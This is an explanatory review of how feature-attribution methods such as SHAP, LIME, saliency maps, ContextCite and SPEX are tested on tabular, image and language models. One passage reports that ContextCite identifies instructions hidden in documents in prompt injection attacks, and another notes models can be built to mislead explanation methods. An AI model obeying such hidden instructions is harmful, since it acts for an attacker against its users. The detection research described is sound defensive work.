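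A dataset counts as unstable if it has even one unstable pair, so datasets with many features have many more chances to qualify. The preprint calls 68% a conservative lower bound because 20 models may miss some unstable pairs, but it gives the survey's power to detect them as 60% in one place and 32% in another. The survey can also count stable pairs as unstable by chance. A pair whose order reverses in only 5% of models would cross the 10% threshold about 8% of the time, and in a dataset with 20 such pairs, at least one would probably cross it. The survey is reasonable evidence that reversals are common somewhere in a ranking, but the exact percentage deserves little weight.

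The more detailed tests suggest that reversals occur only when features are both correlated and similar in importance. In a breast cancer dataset, two measurements of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98 changed places almost half the time. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82, changed places only 2% of the time because one feature was clearly more important. In data from LendingClub, none of the three correlated pairs was unstable.

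In a simulation with five correlated kinds of income, Caraker and colleagues found that 43% of 6,602 rejected loan applicants would be given a different main reason for their rejection depending on which of 25 models the lender had trained.

Their solution, DASH, averages the global SHAP scores of many retrained models. They recommend at least 25 models and report that this reduces reversals to below 1%. But in their breast cancer test, averages over 25 models still put the two tumour measurements in different orders 30% of the time. The figure fell to zero for averages over 50 models, probably because they had trained only 50 models, so there was only one average to compute.

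An average over models also doesn't explain the one model that rejected an applicant. For researchers who want to learn about the world, several earlier methods report how much good models disagree instead of averaging over them. According to *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024), Fisher and colleagues calculate a feature's importance in every model of a given type that performs well enough, then report the range. ShapleyVIC does something similar with SAGE values and adds confidence intervals.

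*Partial Order in Chaos* (2021) proposes showing users only the statements on which all the good models agree. Suppose that for one applicant three equally accurate models give these scores:

| Model | Income | Debt | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 6 | 7 |
| 2 | 10 | 7 | 5 |
| 3 | 8 | 7 | 7 |

In all three models, each feature raised the predicted risk and income raised it most. The order of debt and missed payments differs between models, so the method leaves those two unranked. Widening the set of models can only remove statements from the explanation, so its length depends on how much accuracy the analyst is willing to give up when deciding which models count as good.

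## Tests on tabular and image models

Theorems can prove that attributions sometimes fail, but finding out how often they fail requires tests on trained models. The main difficulty is that researchers rarely know the right answer. If they already knew which pixels a classifier relied on, they wouldn't need an attribution. Bilodeau and colleagues got round this by querying their networks directly. Most other tests follow one of three designs:

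- Researchers plant a feature that the model must use and check whether it gets the credit. This provides a known right answer, but only for an artificial task.
- They replace the model's weights with random numbers and check whether the scores change. Scores that stay the same can't describe what the model learned, but scores that change may still be wrong.
- They remove the features with the highest scores and measure how much accuracy falls. This works on any dataset, but the result also depends on what replaces the removed features and on whether the researchers retrain the model.

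### Planted features

It is hard to make sure that a model uses a planted feature. If every X-ray from a cancer centre carries a watermark, a network trained on these X-rays might use the watermark, the tumours or both. A saliency map that highlights only the tumours could therefore be correct.

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, solved this problem by randomising the labels. They randomly assigned photographs of two similar bird species to a positive or negative class, then altered only the positive ones with a watermark, blurring, pixel noise, or a change in brightness or hue. Since the birds no longer gave any information about the class, a model could do better than chance only by using the alteration. Of the 100 networks they trained this way, 70 exceeded 95% accuracy.

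For these 70, the team added up the absolute scores of all pixels and calculated the share inside the altered area, which should have been close to 100%. SHAP did best of the five methods tested, averaging 69%. Random scores would have given 40%, because the altered area covered 40% of the image on average. The average pixel inside the area therefore had a score about 3.3 times as large as the average pixel outside it, but a reader of the map would still conclude that the model used the bird to some extent.

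Part of the shortfall may be estimation error. Suppose a method gives every pixel inside the area a score of 1 and every other pixel a random error with an average size of 0.3. The errors cancel out on average, but their absolute values don't, and the share is

$$\frac{0.4\times1}{0.4\times1+0.6\times0.3}\approx69\%.$$

The methods were better at detecting a watermark than its absence. When a photograph has no watermark, that absence is the reason for the negative prediction. LIME can hide a patch that contains a watermark, but it can't add one to a patch that lacks it. When the team varied how visible the alterations were, SHAP gave more visible watermarks a larger share, while the other combinations of method and alteration showed no consistent trend. This is unfortunate, because people most need help with the alterations they can't see.

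In another experiment, the birds kept some of their predictive value. Each photograph kept its true label with probability $r$ and otherwise got the opposite one. Zhou and colleagues worked out what the Shapley value would then be if the altered area and the rest of the photograph were two players and accuracy were the value of a coalition. Take $r=0.8$ and a perfect model. Its accuracy is 50% with neither player, 100% with the altered area, whether or not the rest is present, and at most 80% with the rest alone. The altered area therefore gets at least

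$$\tfrac12\big[(100-50)+(100-80)\big]=35$$

of the 50 points, or 70%. SHAP's scores for watermarks fell as $r$ rose, as this calculation would suggest, but its scores for the other alterations did not. Zhou and colleagues find this concerning. However, their calculation divides the model's accuracy over many photographs, whereas SHAP divides the output for one photograph. A mismatch between the two doesn't prove that SHAP made an error.

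The precautions taken by Zhou and colleagues cast doubt on some earlier planted tests. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019) reported that some methods were more likely than others to give irrelevant features high scores. Zhou and colleagues object that one of the answers this benchmark assumes to be right could be wrong. If an object and its background each predict the label perfectly, a model can ignore the object, and a low score for the object would then be correct.

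### Signals that nobody suspects

People who use attributions to look for faults usually don't know what they are looking for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, designed a test for this situation. In one of their three tasks, a network estimated a child's stage of bone development from an X-ray of the hand. They added a hospital tag to all the training X-rays of children before puberty. To check whether a network relied on the tag, they added it to X-rays the network had put in other classes. They classed the network as "spurious" if this changed its prediction to "before puberty" more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it did so less than 10% of the time.

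The team then scored the visual similarity of saliency maps, with 1 meaning that two images are identical. Scores of 0.2 to 0.4 indicate weak similarity, and scores above 0.75 indicate high similarity. The table shows the results for bone age. Guided backpropagation is a version of the gradient that discards negative values as it works back through the network.

| What the team compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
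|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious model's map of a tagged X-ray, and a map showing only the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal model's map of a tagged X-ray, and a map showing only the tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| The two models' maps of an untagged X-ray | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The first row shows that the methods can reveal the model's reliance on the tag if the analyst looks at a tagged X-ray. But the second row shows that the tag also stands out when the model does not use it. In the dog breed task, the gradient map resembled the tag more closely for the normal model (0.76) than for the spurious one (0.71). A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the model uses it.

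The third row represents an analyst who doesn't suspect the tag and looks only at untagged X-rays. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods fail to reveal the problem in this case. Their similarity scores don't quite show this, because the two models' maps were only weakly similar for three of the four methods. The conclusion is still right in practice, because an analyst usually has no normal model for comparison, and a map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image.

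The methods also performed poorly when the planted signal was a blurred background, even though the researchers knew where to look. The study didn't test SHAP or LIME. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, also from 2022, proposes a different measure that can compare all types of explanation, and suggests, more optimistically, that some of them can detect unknown signals.

A developer can also build a model to mislead explanation methods that work by perturbing its inputs, though none of the models in these tests were built to do that.

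### Features that help without predicting the outcome

A suppressor variable is a feature that has no relationship with the outcome but still improves predictions. For example, the normal level of a blood marker may differ between men and women even though a disease is equally common in both. Sex alone then doesn't help predict who has the disease, but a model given a patient's sex can make more accurate predictions from the marker.

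The simplest case has a signal $s$ and a disturbance $\rho$, which are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The features are $x_1=s+\rho$ and $x_2=\rho$, and the outcome is $s$. The best model subtracts the disturbance:

$$f(x)=x_1-x_2=s.$$

The second feature is unrelated to the outcome, but the model needs it because the best model using $x_1$ alone explains only half of the outcome's variance.

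For a record with $s=1$ and $\rho=2$, $x_1$ is 3, the suppressor $x_2$ is 2, and the output is 1. The marginal rule gives them scores of 3 and −2. Under the conditional rule, the expected output is $x_1/2=1.5$ given only $x_1$ and 0 given only $x_2$, so the scores are 1.25 and −0.25. Over the whole population, the suppressor's average absolute score is 71% of that of $x_1$ under the marginal rule and 45% under the conditional rule, so switching to the conditional rule reduces the suppressor's credit but doesn't remove it. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reports that many popular methods credit suppressors and that, for Shapley values, the result may depend on the value function.

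In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021) tested this on a larger scale, using 100 generated datasets of 1,000 images with 64 pixels each. The class affected pixels in the upper left and lower left corners, while a disturbance unrelated to the class affected the upper left and upper right corners. A linear classifier could therefore use the upper right corner to remove the disturbance from the upper left. Wilming and colleagues defined a pixel as important only if it was statistically related to the class, so every pixel in the right half counted as unimportant.

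They measured success by the chance that a randomly chosen important pixel has a larger absolute score than a randomly chosen unimportant one. Guessing gives 0.5. LIME and permutation importance levelled off at around 0.6, even when the classifier was almost perfect. SHAP, which they ran with an option that accounts for correlations, did moderately well. The best methods came close to 1. One of these calculates the covariance of each feature with the model's output. In the two-feature example, the covariance is 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$, because $x_2$ is unrelated to the output $s$.

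A later paper, *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023), derives formulas for a two-feature classification problem and finds that most of the methods studied give the suppressor a nonzero score when the noise is correlated. *XAI-TRIS* (2023) extends the experiments to images that require nonlinear models. It also criticises other benchmarks with known answers for leaving out realistic correlations between an object and its background, which can turn background pixels into suppressors.

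Whether these results count against SHAP and LIME depends on what the scores are meant to explain. The model uses the suppressor, so a score of zero would misdescribe how the model works. A hospital deciding whether to record patients' sex also needs to know that doing so improves the diagnosis. But the results show that a doctor shouldn't take a high score as evidence that a feature is linked to the disease, even when the model is linear and perfectly accurate.

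### Randomising the weights

An edge detector, a simple program that outlines the objects in an image, can produce what looks like a convincing saliency map without using the classifier at all. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a test to detect attribution methods whose maps similarly don't depend on the classifier. They took a trained network, replaced its weights with random numbers one layer at a time, starting from the output, and compared the maps before and after. They also trained networks on data with shuffled labels, so the networks could only memorise the training images, and compared the resulting maps with those from normal training.

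"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tested whether attribution maps change when a network's weights are randomized and when the network is trained on shuffled labels. The experiments used Inception v3, a large photograph classifier, and several smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Gradients passed both tests, as did Grad-CAM, which produces a coarse map from the network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random.

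Integrated Gradients maps still looked like the object after randomisation, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score remained similar. But when the team kept the signs of the scores, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they had randomised the top layers.

The factor $(x_i-b_i)$ in Integrated Gradients can produce this pattern. Suppose 80% of the pixels are black, the baseline is also black, and the other pixels are equally bright. The black pixels get a score of zero whatever the weights are. If the gradients of the trained and random networks are unrelated and equally often positive and negative, the two rankings by absolute score still have a correlation of 0.98, because they agree on which pixels are black. If the scores keep their signs, the correlation is zero. Someone who looks only at the digit's outline could easily mistake the random network's map for a real explanation.

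The 2018 tests didn't include SHAP or LIME, and Yona and Greenfeld (2021) questioned one of the main results in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They point out that the test images usually contained a single object in the centre. An untrained network can respond to that object because nothing else is there, so similar maps from trained and untrained networks don't necessarily mean that the method ignores the model.

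They therefore built tasks in which a trained network should rely on different parts of the input than an untrained one. In one task, each image combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the correct label depended only on the espresso. The untrained network's map highlighted both photographs, while the trained network's highlighted only the espresso. This was true for both the ordinary gradient and guided backpropagation, which had failed in 2018 but passed here.

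Their result makes both passing and failing the test look less decisive. A method can fail because of the images, and passing proves very little. A saliency map produced by a random number generator seeded with the network's weights would pass, because it would change completely whenever the weights changed.

*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the randomisation test to saliency maps from an image classifier called HiT. The rank correlation between the maps before and after randomisation is low, though the Pearson correlation is higher. The paper takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees", but the test shows only that the maps depend on the model's weights, which is a much weaker claim.

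### Removing the top-scored features

Deletion tests check an explanation more directly, by removing the highest-scoring pixels. If the scores are right, accuracy should fall faster than when random pixels are removed. But an image with thousands of pixels greyed out is unlike the training images, so accuracy may fall for that reason alone.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in every ImageNet photograph with the average colour. The accuracy of their ResNet-50 network fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information was therefore still in the images, and the original network had failed mainly because it had not been trained on images with pixels replaced.

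Hooker and colleagues' benchmark, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), removes the top-scored 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels from every training and test image, trains five new networks and averages their accuracy. A larger fall in accuracy counts as a better result. They tested 18 ways of scoring pixels on three collections of photographs. Gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than random scores. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of noisy copies of an image, did worse than a single gradient. Two of its variants did far better than random scores. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance.

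Retraining, however, changes what the test measures, because the new network can learn to use pixels that the old one ignored. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equally good predictors and the original model uses only $x_1$. A correct attribution gives all the credit to $x_1$. After $x_1$ is removed, the new model uses $x_2$ and is just as accurate. As Zhou and colleagues point out, ROAR therefore counts the correct attribution as a failure. Tests without retraining also have trouble with redundancy, for the same reason that leave-one-out does.

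Hooker and colleagues recognised that redundancy can delay the fall in accuracy, and recommended looking at several levels of removal. They also argued for retraining, using artificial data in which only four of the 16 features were related to the outcome. When they removed the other 12 first, the original model's accuracy fell quickly, while retrained models lost no accuracy until informative features were removed. They concluded that the test without retraining had wrongly given a good score to the worst possible ranking.

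The 12 features were suppressors because they shared a strong disturbance with the informative ones. The original model would have used them to cancel the disturbance, so removing them took away something it relied on. But the four informative features contained enough information for a new model to cancel the disturbance without the other 12. The test without retraining therefore measures how much the original model relies on the removed features, mixed with the effects of strange inputs, while the test with retraining measures what any model could learn from the remaining data.

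The shape of the removed area can also reveal the class. If an attribution method always highlights the bird, removing the highlighted pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole that a retrained network may recognise. A study by You and colleagues found that this kind of leak can occur with methods that choose a group of image patches. A separate network trained to predict the class from the group's shape alone was right 13.4% of the time for one gradient-based method, compared with about 0.1% for guessing.

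### Do regions really do better than pixels?

In deletion tests, maps that highlight large, smooth regions tend to do better than maps of scattered pixels. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran ROAR on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. When pixels were removed according to scores from Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation or DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, accuracy didn't fall until 70% of them were gone. Grad-CAM, whose maps are smooth, did slightly better than the paper's own detailed maps. Smoothing the paper's maps removed the difference.

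Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, investigated this effect, and a version of their paper for a 2026 workshop gives a very clear demonstration. They removed either random pixels or one random rectangle of the same total size from photographs of 200 bird species, without using any attribution method, and then retrained the network. The table shows its accuracy:

| Share of the image removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
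|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pixels | 76% | 73% | 71% | 68% | 62% |
| One random rectangle | 66% | 44% | 28% | 17% | 5% |

The rectangles contain no information about what the model uses, yet they score far better than random pixels as explanations under ROAR. A network can often infer a missing pixel from its neighbours, but not when the bird's whole head is missing.

They then blurred the maps of several attribution methods. The data processing inequality, a result from information theory, implies that blurring can't add information about the model, because it uses only the map itself. Blurring nevertheless improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, which covered three datasets, nine kinds of map and three levels of removal. In ROAD, a variant of ROAR with a different removal procedure, it improved the result in 78 of 81.

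The 81 comparisons aren't independent, and some of the differences were small. The result for Grad-CAM, whose maps are already smooth, was inconclusive. But the bias is clear enough that a better ROAR score doesn't show that regions describe the model more faithfully. At least part of their advantage comes from the test, which removes whole regions at once. The same caution applies to any method that scores segments of an image, such as LIME with superpixels or XRAI.

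A fairer comparison would have both methods remove the same shapes. For example, researchers could divide each image into superpixels, rank them by the sum of their pixel scores, and compare this ranking with the one from the region method. They could also include a random ranking of the same superpixels. Any remaining difference would come from the scores rather than the shapes.

### The Sum-of-Parts experiments

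The system by You and colleagues, whose theory concerns the errors of single-feature scores, builds a new model that can use only groups of features, rather than explaining an existing model. It runs the original network separately on each learned group of image patches, keeping the network's weights unchanged and hiding the other patches. A trained component then gives each group a weight, and the final prediction is the weighted sum of the outputs.

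Several tests compared this system with groups made from ordinary attribution scores. For SHAP, LIME and other methods, the 20% of patches with the highest scores formed a single group. One test used ImageNet-S, a set of photographs with outlines of the objects. Another used CosmoGrid, a set of simulated maps of matter in the universe, from which a network estimates two physical quantities.

| Model | Error rate on ImageNet-S | Mean squared error on CosmoGrid |
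|---|---|---|
| Unmodified network | 9.7% | 0.009 |
| Sum-of-Parts, up to 20 groups | 26.7% | 0.025 |
| Top 20% by SHAP, one group | 30.6% | 0.028 |
| Top 20% by LIME, one group | 32.7% | 0.049 |
| Top 20% by Integrated Gradients, one group | 58.1% | 0.042 |

Sum-of-Parts had the lowest errors of the methods that use groups, but it made nearly three times as many mistakes on photographs as the unmodified network. Its lead over SHAP was small, and their reported margins of error overlap on both datasets.

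The comparison also favours Sum-of-Parts because it can combine several groups. With two learned groups, its error rate on photographs was 6 percentage points higher than with five, and more than five made little difference. Two groups would therefore give an error rate of about 33%, slightly worse than SHAP's single group. The advantage seems to come from having more groups rather than from choosing better ones.

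SHAP was at a further disadvantage because You and colleagues allowed it only 20 runs of the network per image. With 196 patches, for example, adding them one at a time in a single random order would take 196 runs. SHAP's scores were probably very noisy, and it might have done better with more runs.

Sum-of-Parts also did well in tests without retraining. In an insertion test, which adds the highest-scoring features first and tracks how quickly the output recovers, it scored 0.930, compared with 0.878 for SHAP and 0.859 for LIME. In a deletion test, where lower is better, it scored 0.109, compared with 0.421 for SHAP and 0.476 for LIME. You et al. caution that deletion scores favour models that use few features, however faithful the explanation is. The learned groups also have a built-in advantage, because Sum-of-Parts makes its predictions from them.

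The groups matched the outlines of objects better than the alternatives did, with an overlap of 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.39 for SHAP. This makes them easier to recognise, but it doesn't show that they reflect how the network makes its predictions, since a network may use the background. When the new model was right, 64.9% of the content of its groups belonged to objects, compared with 57.3% when it was wrong. This difference may arise because relying on the background causes mistakes, or because objects are harder to find in difficult photographs.

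On CosmoGrid, the researchers worked with cosmologists to interpret the groups. Voids, which are large regions with little matter, received an average of 50.7% of the weight in estimates of the universe's matter density, compared with 34.0% for dense clusters. An earlier study also found that voids were the most important structures for such predictions. The weights show exactly how the new model combines its groups, but the original network may use the maps differently. The new model's mean squared error is also almost three times that of the original.

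## Tests on language models

A language model outputs text, but a value function has to return a number. The usual solution is to keep the original response fixed and measure how probable it is when parts of the input are missing. Suppose the model receives a context $C$, such as a news article, and a question $Q$, and writes a response $R$ with tokens $r_1,\dots,r_n$. If $C_S$ is the context with only the parts in $S$, then

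$$f(S)=p(R\mid C_S,Q)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}p(r_t\mid C_S,Q,r_1,\dots,r_{t-1}).$$

Evaluating each coalition takes one run of the model, without generating new text. To explain one sentence of the response, the analyst multiplies only the probabilities of that sentence's tokens. For a text classifier, $f$ can instead be the score of the chosen class.

This value function measures the probability of the response's exact wording. If removing a sentence makes the model more likely to write "the French capital" than "Paris", the probability of the original response falls even though the answer is the same.

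An analyst can remove part of a text by deleting it or replacing it with a placeholder. Deletion can change the meaning of the rest. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which John lives in Boston, Charlie lives in New York, and "he" sometimes visits San Francisco. Deleting the sentence about Charlie makes "he" refer to John. Placeholders keep the other words in position, but a text full of them is unlike ordinary writing.

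The choice of unit also changes what deletion measures. Deleting "Tower" from "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" removes almost no information because the rest of the sentence makes the word obvious, so the word gets a low score even if the model depends heavily on the fact. Deleting the whole sentence tests whether the model depends on this particular statement of the fact, and deleting the document tests whether it depends on the source.

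### ContextCite

Cohen-Wang and colleagues score sentences by how much they cause the model to write its response. This differs from finding sentences that support the response. If the model misreads a sentence and makes a false claim, that sentence caused the claim but doesn't support it. Their method, ContextCite, has three steps:

1. Create a number of shortened contexts, often just 32, by keeping or deleting each sentence with probability 1/2.
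2. For each one, compute the probability $p$ of the original response and convert it to log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, which makes them easier to fit with a linear model.
3. Fit a linear model to the log-odds with the lasso, using only the presence or absence of each sentence. The coefficients are the scores.

This method is close to LIME with a very wide kernel. In one example, the language model was asked which artist had worked with King Crimson and released a solo album in 2011, and it answered Steven Wilson. The highest score, 7.96, went to a sentence in a passage about his 2011 album, and the second highest, 5.17, went to one in a passage about his collaborations. In the linear model, including the second-ranked sentence multiplies the odds of the response by $e^{5.17}$, or about 176.

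Such a small number of runs is enough because most responses depend on only a few sentences. In an example about the weather in Antarctica, only two of the context's 98 sentences mattered much, and the effect of removing both was about the sum of their separate effects. In theory, the number of runs needed grows in proportion to $k\ln d$, where $d$ is the number of sentences and $k$ is the number that matter. Going from 98 sentences to 872, the longest context in one of the datasets, would increase the number of runs by only about half if $k$ stayed the same.

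The team tested ContextCite on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, using two small open models from 2024, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. One test deleted the highest-scoring sentences and measured how far the log-probability of the response fell. The other checked whether the scores predicted the effects of random deletions. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat scores based on gradients, similarity of meaning, leave-one-out and attention weights (the weights a model uses to combine information from different tokens). Attention scores came close on Llama but did poorly on Phi-3.

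Trinh, Zhu and Szyller later ran the same kind of tests in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026). For Llama-3-8B, ContextCite's predictions had rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.97 with the actual effects of random deletions. This test favours ContextCite because it learns its scores from random deletions. Deleting the highest-scoring sentences from an otherwise complete context is a more independent check.

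Redundancy is a serious weakness, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues recognise. In the earlier context, ten sentences each state the answer. A random deletion has a 1 in 1,024 chance of removing all ten, so 32 runs have about a 3% chance of including such a deletion. Without one, the response stays probable in every run, and the lasso gives all ten sentences scores near zero.

The team suggests testing the linear model on deletions it wasn't fitted to. In this case the prediction error would be tiny, because those deletions, like the ones used for fitting, would almost always leave at least one of the ten sentences in place. Removing the whole context would reveal the problem in a single run.

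ContextCite does best when one sentence has a large effect, as in a prompt injection attack, where someone hides an instruction in a document the model will read. ContextCite ranked the hidden instruction first more than 95% of the time. Two of the test sets contained only about 20 attacks each, but the result is plausible because a successful attack overrides the rest of the context.

### Cheaper leave-one-out

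Leave-one-out is simpler than ContextCite but needs a separate run for every sentence. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, reduce the cost in several ways that can be combined:

- Reuse the calculations for the text before the deleted sentence, which the deletion doesn't affect. This saves about half the work without changing the scores.
- Score whole paragraphs first, keep the highest-scoring ones and score sentences only within those.
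- Compute the scores with a smaller model from the same family, while keeping the large model's response.
- Use the smaller model only to discard unimportant sentences, then score the rest with the large model.

Suppose a context has ten paragraphs of ten sentences. Ordinary leave-one-out runs the model on 100 texts of 99 sentences, or 9,900 sentences in total. Scoring paragraphs first takes ten texts of 90 sentences, and if the analyst then keeps two paragraphs, scoring their sentences takes 20 texts of 19 sentences. Together, the two steps use 1,280 sentences, almost eight times fewer.

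Liu and colleagues tried to reproduce the leave-one-out scores of two models with 70 and 72 billion parameters. On questions from HotpotQA, a dataset where each answer needs facts from several documents, the score for deleting a paragraph had a correlation of 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' scores, which supports the paragraph shortcut. At its fastest, the combined system was more than 300 times as fast as ordinary leave-one-out, and scoring a response took about a thirtieth of the time it took to write it.

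The paragraph shortcut can fail when the context repeats a fact. If two paragraphs state the answer, deleting either one changes little, so the shortcut may discard both. If it keeps only one, the sentence stating the answer in that paragraph will seem essential, although the model could have used the other paragraph in the full context.

The results of Trinh and colleagues also suggest that AttriBoT's shortcuts can reduce its accuracy. By definition, exact leave-one-out finds the sentence whose deletion lowers the log-probability of the response most. For Llama-3-8B on questions about Wikipedia articles, deleting AttriBoT's top choice produced a drop of 38.9, compared with 64.2 for ContextCite's. Unless the two set-ups differed, AttriBoT's approximations must have missed the most important sentence in many cases. For Qwen3-8B, AttriBoT's drop was larger, at 99.8 compared with 61.7.

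### Finding interactions with SPEX

ContextCite and leave-one-out both give each part of the text a separate score, which can be misleading when words change one another's meaning. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Suppose a classifier outputs +1 for positive reviews and −1 for negative ones. Hiding "never" leaves "fails to impress", which gives −1. Assume hiding "fails" also gives −1, and hiding both gives +1.

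Whichever of the two words enters first then lowers the output by 2, and the other raises it by 2. Each word has a Shapley value of zero, although hiding either one reverses the classification. In the real example, the effects don't cancel exactly, and methods that score words separately give both "never" and "fails" positive scores.

SPEX instead writes the output as a sum over groups of words, called a Fourier representation:

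$$f(S)=\sum_{T}(-1)^{|T\cap S|}F(T).$$

The term for a group $T$ is $+F(T)$ if an even number of its words are present and $-F(T)$ if an odd number are. The simplified example needs only one term, with $F(\{\text{never},\text{fails}\})=1$. Describing it with dividends would take three numbers, −2 for each word and 4 for the pair.

The Fourier form can be longer. An output that is 1 only when two words are both present needs one dividend but four Fourier terms. The main advantage of the Fourier form is that it is less sensitive to noise. The dividend of a five-word group adds and subtracts 32 outputs, so if their errors are independent, the dividend's typical error is more than five times that of a single output. A Fourier term is an average over all the outputs, which reduces such errors.

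The few large terms are hard to find among all $2^n$. SPEX finds them by observing how they change sign. If an analyst takes a set of inputs and hides one word where it was present and restores it where it was hidden, every term that contains the word changes sign and the others stay the same. When one large term dominates, the analyst can therefore identify its words by switching each word in turn and checking whether the sign changes.

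Reversing one word at a time would take 1,000 reversals for 1,000 words. SPEX needs only about 50 because it reverses groups of words, chosen using an error-correcting code like those engineers use to recover messages sent over a noisy channel. With the settings Kang and colleagues used, the basic version of the decoding is guaranteed to identify a term if the number of its words plus the number of wrongly observed signs is at most five. To separate the large terms from one another, SPEX first sorts all terms at random into 256 bins, using three different sortings.

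Kang and colleagues measured how well the resulting formula predicted outputs for 10,000 random maskings of each text. They used

$$R^2=1-\frac{\text{sum of squared prediction errors}}{\text{sum of squared deviations from the average output}}.$$

An $R^2$ of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 is the score for always predicting the average. On long texts, SPEX did up to 20% better than methods that score features separately. Human annotators had marked the sentences needed to answer HotpotQA questions, and SPEX recovered more of these sentences than other interaction methods did. This shows agreement with people, but a model may not use the same sentences as an annotator.

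In a case study, GPT-4o mini answered a question about a runaway trolley that was heading away from five people. Pulling the lever would have been pointless, but the model gave the wrong answer 92.1% of the time. SHAP gave the most negative scores to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley", which suggests the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle. This hypothesis is reasonable but rests on one example, and rewording the question would test it.

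### Boosted trees as a stand-in

For 100 features, SPEX takes about 20,000 model runs, far fewer than the 75 million possible groups of five features but still too many for a large model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method based on the observation that when a group of features has an important joint effect, smaller groups within it usually do too. For example, if three words have an important joint effect, pairs of them usually do as well. Butler and colleagues checked this in 20 examples from each of two tasks. When they removed one member from an important group, the remaining group was also among the important ones more than 80% of the time.

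Boosted trees are good at finding such patterns because each tree adds one feature at a time. ProxySPEX therefore runs the language model on random maskings, trains boosted trees to predict its outputs, and calculates the trees' Fourier terms exactly. It keeps the largest terms and can refit their coefficients to the language model's outputs. In two tasks, about 200 terms were enough to preserve the trees' accuracy.

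The tests used four datasets:

| Dataset | Features | Features per example | Model explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | words | 256–512 | DistilBERT |
| HotpotQA | sentences | 64–128 | Llama-3.1-8B |
| DROP (questions that require counting or arithmetic) | words | 256–512 | Llama-3-8B |
| MS-COCO (photographs with captions) | image patches and words | 60–85 | CLIP |

On average, ProxySPEX predicted outputs on masked inputs about 15% to 25% better than the lasso, which scores features separately. More runs helped ProxySPEX but eventually stopped helping the lasso, as expected if the remaining errors came from interactions. On film reviews and captions, ProxySPEX was as accurate as SPEX with about a tenth of the runs. Total computing time fell less, to about a third for reviews and a fifth for captions, because training the trees also takes time.

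It still needs much more computation than ContextCite. The tests used at most $8n\log_2 n$ runs, or about 5,300 for 100 sentences. The extra computation is easier to justify when the analyst needs to know how parts of the text work together than when one or two sentences clearly produced the response.

ProxySPEX can also miss an interaction whose smaller parts have no effect, as in the simplified "never fails" example. The average output there is zero whether or not "never" is present, and the same is true of "fails", so the tree-building procedure doesn't improve predictions by splitting on either word first. Butler and colleagues found in simulations that boosted trees did worse on functions with this structure.

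In the caption task, words and parts of a photograph are players in the same game. CLIP measures how well a caption matches a photograph, so an interaction can connect a word with the part of the photograph it describes. In a separate test of SPEX on a photograph of a dog with a basketball, patches showing the dog and the ball had positive interactions. Patches showing different parts of the dog had negative interactions, which means they were partly redundant and gives an analyst a reason to score them as one group.

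### Why Shapley values can have a negative R²

Butler and colleagues say they left SHAP out of their main comparison because the SPEX experiments had already shown that SHAP scores can have an $R^2$ below zero. A negative $R^2$ means that adding up the scores of the visible words predicts the output less accurately than always guessing the average.

The ten redundant sentences show how this can happen even with exact scores. Each has a Shapley value of 1/10, so when five sentences are present, the sum predicts an output of 0.5, but the actual output is 1. A random masking hides each sentence with probability 1/2, so about five are usually present and the prediction is usually far too low. The actual output is 1 for 1,023 of the 1,024 coalitions, so always predicting the average is almost perfect. $R^2$ compares the errors of the Shapley values with the errors of that baseline, and it is about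 −280.

The Shapley values predict poorly because the regression that defines them emphasizes different coalitions from the $R^2$ test, not because the values are wrong. The regression gives the most weight to coalitions that are nearly empty or nearly full, and completeness forces the sum of the values to be right for the empty and full contexts. The $R^2$ test weights all coalitions equally, and almost all coalitions of a long text contain about half the words.

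The lasso has an advantage because it fits the same kind of random maskings that the test uses. In the loan game, the Shapley values have an $R^2$ of 0.58, while the best linear fit to equally weighted coalitions has 0.87. But for the ten redundant sentences, even the best linear fit has an $R^2$ of only 0.01.

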